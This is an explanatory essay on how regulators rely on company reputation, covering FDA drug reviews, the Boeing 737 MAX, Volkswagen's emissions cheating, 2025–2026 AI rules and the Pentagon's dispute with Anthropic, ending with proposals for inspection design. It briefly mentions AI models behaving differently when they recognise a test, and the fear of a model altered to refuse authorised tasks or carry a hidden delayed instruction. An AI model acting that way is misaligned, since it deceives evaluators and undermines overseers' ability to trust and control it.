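Regulators can demand evidence that experts and journalists can't get, so they have less need to rely on a company's reputation, but they may still give it too much weight. Researchers have studied this most closely in drug approval.

### Drug companies and review times

The FDA, the US agency that cleared the Theranos herpes test, must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. The agency's review times are on record, so researchers can check whether they depend on the applicant as well as the drug.

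In *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval* (1997), the economist Mary Olson studied reviews between 1990 and 1992. After allowing for differences between the drugs, she found that companies with fewer lines of business and heavier research spending got faster reviews. Olson thinks reviewers use such traits to judge a company's reputation or the quality of its application, and so worry less about approving a dangerous or useless drug.

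The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues covered a longer period in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, using 766 new drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000. They attributed large companies' faster approvals mainly to two causes. Reviewers knew these companies from earlier submissions, and the effect of this familiarity grew when companies merged. The FDA also favoured the first drugs for a disease, because patients were pressing for a treatment.

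*Arbiter of science* (2012) examined 839 drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004 and found that companies with higher scientific standing got faster approval. The blog post *FDA Serves Status* quotes what seems to be an earlier version of the study, which found that companies in the top 15 percent got approval roughly 200 days sooner, a large difference when a standard review took one to two years.

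A faster review may be just as strict. All 839 drugs were eventually approved, so the study can't show whether regulators approved bad drugs from famous companies or rejected good ones from obscure companies.

### Favour or fair inference

Reviewers may have been favouring companies they admired or wanted to please, or they may have been drawing a fair inference from past submissions. Suppose a reviewer expects one application in ten to have a hidden, serious flaw, and gives that expectation as much weight as ten past applications. If a company then submits 20 sound applications, the reviewer's estimate of the chance of such a flaw in the next one should fall to about 1 in 30, and checking it a little faster would be reasonable.

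A large company's advantage doesn't prove that it has captured the regulator. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) modelled an agency that learns about products over time while under political pressure, and argued that large companies could do better even if they didn't control the agency.

If regulators infer carefully from a company's reputation, a good record in heart drugs should help it most with its next heart drug. *Arbiter of science* found that reputation in unrelated fields sped up approval more than reputation in the drug's own field. This looks more like a halo effect than careful inference, although a company with broad scientific strength may also employ people who write clearer applications.

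The same study found that a company's standing mattered more after another company withdrew a major product. Nervous reviewers may have looked harder for any sign of quality. They may also have thought that approving a famous company's drug would be easier to defend if something went wrong.

Safety records after approval would be a better test. If reviewers give familiar companies the right amount of credit, the drugs they approve faster because of it should be withdrawn for safety reasons about as often as other drugs. More frequent withdrawals would suggest too much credit, and fewer would suggest too little. The FDA could also have a second team assess the statistics in some applications without knowing who submitted them.

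### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration lets approved Boeing employees carry out many safety checks on its behalf. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing's staff were responsible for 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans at first, and for 79 of 91 by November 2016.

The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings set it off on flights in October 2018 and March 2019. Both flights crashed, killing 346 people in total.

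Boeing had made MCAS much stronger during development. The *Seattle Times* reported that a safety assessment sent to the FAA listed 0.6 degrees as the most the software could move the tail, but the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees. Investigators for a House of Representatives committee found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result catastrophic. The usual assumption was that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA the test pilot's result. In a 2021 settlement, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS.

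Delegation was defensible in itself, because the FAA could never employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and American air travel had become extremely safe under this system. But Boeing's good record came from earlier aircraft without this software. The FAA could have asked for the final settings, put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, fed the software a false sensor reading and timed their responses. That would have taken only days and required no opinion of Boeing's management.

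### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's case was different, because regulators had a measurement and relied on it too much. American officials approved its diesel cars using a laboratory test with a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the pattern and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had engineers from West Virginia University measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The group expected the models sold in America to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, though both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which made it harder to blame the equipment or the method for the Volkswagen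 results.

Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulator tested the repaired cars, found that they still polluted too much, and kept asking questions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models.

Regulators could have made the road measurements themselves, since they already used portable equipment on heavy trucks. They could also have varied the laboratory test without warning. AI regulators face a similar problem with models that recognise tests, except that a model may behave differently during a test even if nobody programmed it to.

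### What AI rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that signs the safety chapter sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, describing its tests and reasoning. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find anyone qualified. The first exception depends heavily on the company's judgment, but the European Commission can check that judgment by demanding documents and testing the model itself.

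California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. They must also report serious incidents to the state. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and they must keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

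After amendments, New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It also sets up a state office to oversee developers.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is a two-page agreement between President Trump and six companies, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: controls on each model, an internal team to test those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

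| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outside review | Largest penalty | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | Code voluntary; Commission can enforce the Act's duties since August 2026 | Required, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Test results, unless an evaluator or the Commission repeats them |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required | $1 million per violation | Test results and risk assessments |
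| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Much the same as in California |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Promised | None | Whether the company carries out the checks at all |

As written, the accord goes further than either state law because it includes an external auditor. But Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

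Penalties affect how much a regulator can trust a company's statements. Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly sales publishes a misleading risk assessment and has a one in ten chance of getting caught. Its expected fine for one violation is at most $100,000 in California and $60 million in the EU. The expected fine in California is too small to make the company's statements much more believable, though a public finding that it had lied might cost it far more.

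The federal government also tests models itself. NIST, the US standards agency, says its AI centre has agreements with developers to evaluate models before release and has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that are still unreleased. After an executive order in June, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access before a release.

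Outsiders can hardly tell whether officials hold every company to the same standard. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know how the government planned to vet models. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) feared that this could give some companies a head start. The secrecy doesn't prove favouritism. Publishing the test questions would help companies prepare for them, but the government could publish only the thresholds.

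Distrust of the companies may have weakened the rules. Two weeks before the accord, Bradley Olson of Axios reported that factions in the administration feared new regulations would give the leading developers too much power. If that fear helped prevent binding rules, officials' distrust of the developers left the public relying more on the developers' word.

### The US government's dispute with Anthropic

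In February 2026 the Trump administration moved to cut Anthropic off from government work. Federal judge Rita Lin set out the early record in a March decision, *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024. The government version's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to all but the two prohibited uses.

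The Pentagon's stated reason was that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use their tools, especially in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Anthropic's reason was partly a safety claim. It said it had concluded from its training and testing that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a surveillance system might collect far more than anyone intended and break the law. The company also said that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values, a claim that testing Claude could not settle.

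On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

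Evidence about Claude's security does not explain this well. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it had signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Emil Michael, the official who had led much of the negotiation, warned in a memo that Anthropic could poison Claude's training data or degrade the model through updates. Anthropic answered that it could not reach or alter Claude once the model was running on classified systems, and Michael did not dispute this in his later declaration. The government's lawyer knew of no evidence that Anthropic could change its products without the Pentagon's consent. He said an audit of this was under way, so the designation came before the audit's findings.

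The warning about updates would also apply if another AI supplier's name replaced Anthropic's, because other suppliers update their models too. The recommendation to designate Anthropic did not explain why Anthropic's updates were more dangerous than theirs.

The contract explains more. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. A commander could reasonably object to that in an emergency. But that objection is a reason to buy from someone else, and Lin accepted in the ruling that the Pentagon was free to do so. Dario Amodei had offered to help with the switch, according to another Anthropic executive.

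Officials also openly criticized Anthropic's leaders. Hegseth accused them of "arrogance and betrayal", and Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". In his memo, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The contract dispute can't explain why the ban covered agencies that have nothing to do with war. Lin gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts using Claude to design its website.

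Lin blocked the measures in March. In August she ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon had issued a second designation under a different law, and an appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one on September 25 (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*).

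The appeals court gave the best argument for the government's position. In the majority's view, the Pentagon reasonably feared that the company "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop the model from performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The leaders' motives are relevant to this prediction because people who think a use of their product is wrong might train the next version to refuse it.

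A company that planned secret sabotage would more likely have signed the contract and kept quiet. Anthropic's open refusal is better evidence that it would refuse openly again than that it would sabotage in secret. The Pentagon could guard against refusals without judging anyone's motives by testing each new version of the model on a fixed set of authorised tasks before installing it. Such a test might miss a hidden instruction that took effect only later, but that danger exists with any supplier's model.

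In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Whatever the court decides, a designation can be lawful even if it rests on a poor reading of the evidence.

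The contract terms probably started the dispute, and officials' opinion of Anthropic's leaders probably explains why they went well beyond ending the contract. Four days after the appeals court's decision, Amodei signed the White House accord. The administration accepted his promise to police his own models while the Pentagon still treated his company as a possible saboteur. Those judgments concern different risks, but it is hard to see how officials could have reached both from the same safety evidence.

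Anthropic lost a great deal of business because of its refusal. This is a reason for its admirers to give more weight to its promises, but not to its test scores.

### Checks that depend less on reputation

Regulators can start by applying the same thresholds to every developer. SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train models with more than a set amount of computing power and have over $500 million in yearly revenue, whoever runs them. Legislators can still set a threshold to exempt a developer they favour or catch a rival, but they have to do it in public. A regulator could also use an old case file to run a swap test on its own staff.

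Regulators, like readers of a risk report, should set the standard of evidence before they see the results. Drug companies can agree with the FDA in advance on the design of a major trial, including the main outcome it will measure. An AI regulator could likewise state which test result would require stronger safeguards. The regulator would need to revise the standard regularly, because models soon score near the maximum on tests, but it could make each change before seeing the next model's scores.

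Inspection powers are useful even when a regulator seldom uses them, as long as companies can't predict what it will inspect. Suppose a developer's report contains 100 claims that an inspector could check against internal records, and five are false. An inspector who checks 20 at random has a 68 percent chance of finding at least one false claim, but the chance may be zero if the developer chooses the 20. Randomly assigning auditors helped in Gujarat for much the same reason.

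Random checks work best on claims about records and procedures, such as whether staff reviewed every alert from a monitoring system. Inspectors looking for rare but catastrophic behaviour need to design their own tests and vary them, as Volkswagen's regulators should have done.

### Lighter checks for companies with good records

Treating every company identically can waste inspectors' time. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) describes another experiment in Gujarat, which doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, because the regulator was already sending inspectors to the plants it expected to be dirtiest. The researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

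An AI regulator with a small staff has the same reason to concentrate on the developers most likely to have problems. Lighter checks also reward honest reporting and delay useful products less. In the example of 100 claims, an inspector who checks ten instead of 20 still has a 42 percent chance of finding at least one of the five false ones, so a trusted developer would still risk getting caught if it lied.

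The record must consist of results that someone has checked. A good record in one area should not lead to lighter checks in another, since a company that reports incidents promptly may still design poor tests. A regulator should return to full checks when a developer's new model is much more capable than its last, because the old record provides little evidence about the new danger, as with Boeing's new software.

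Such a system could favour established companies, which have had more time to build a record. A regulator can reduce this advantage by letting a new developer volunteer for extra inspections and earn lighter ones sooner. A developer whose leaders are unpopular with officials should qualify for lighter inspections after the same number of clean ones as any other developer.
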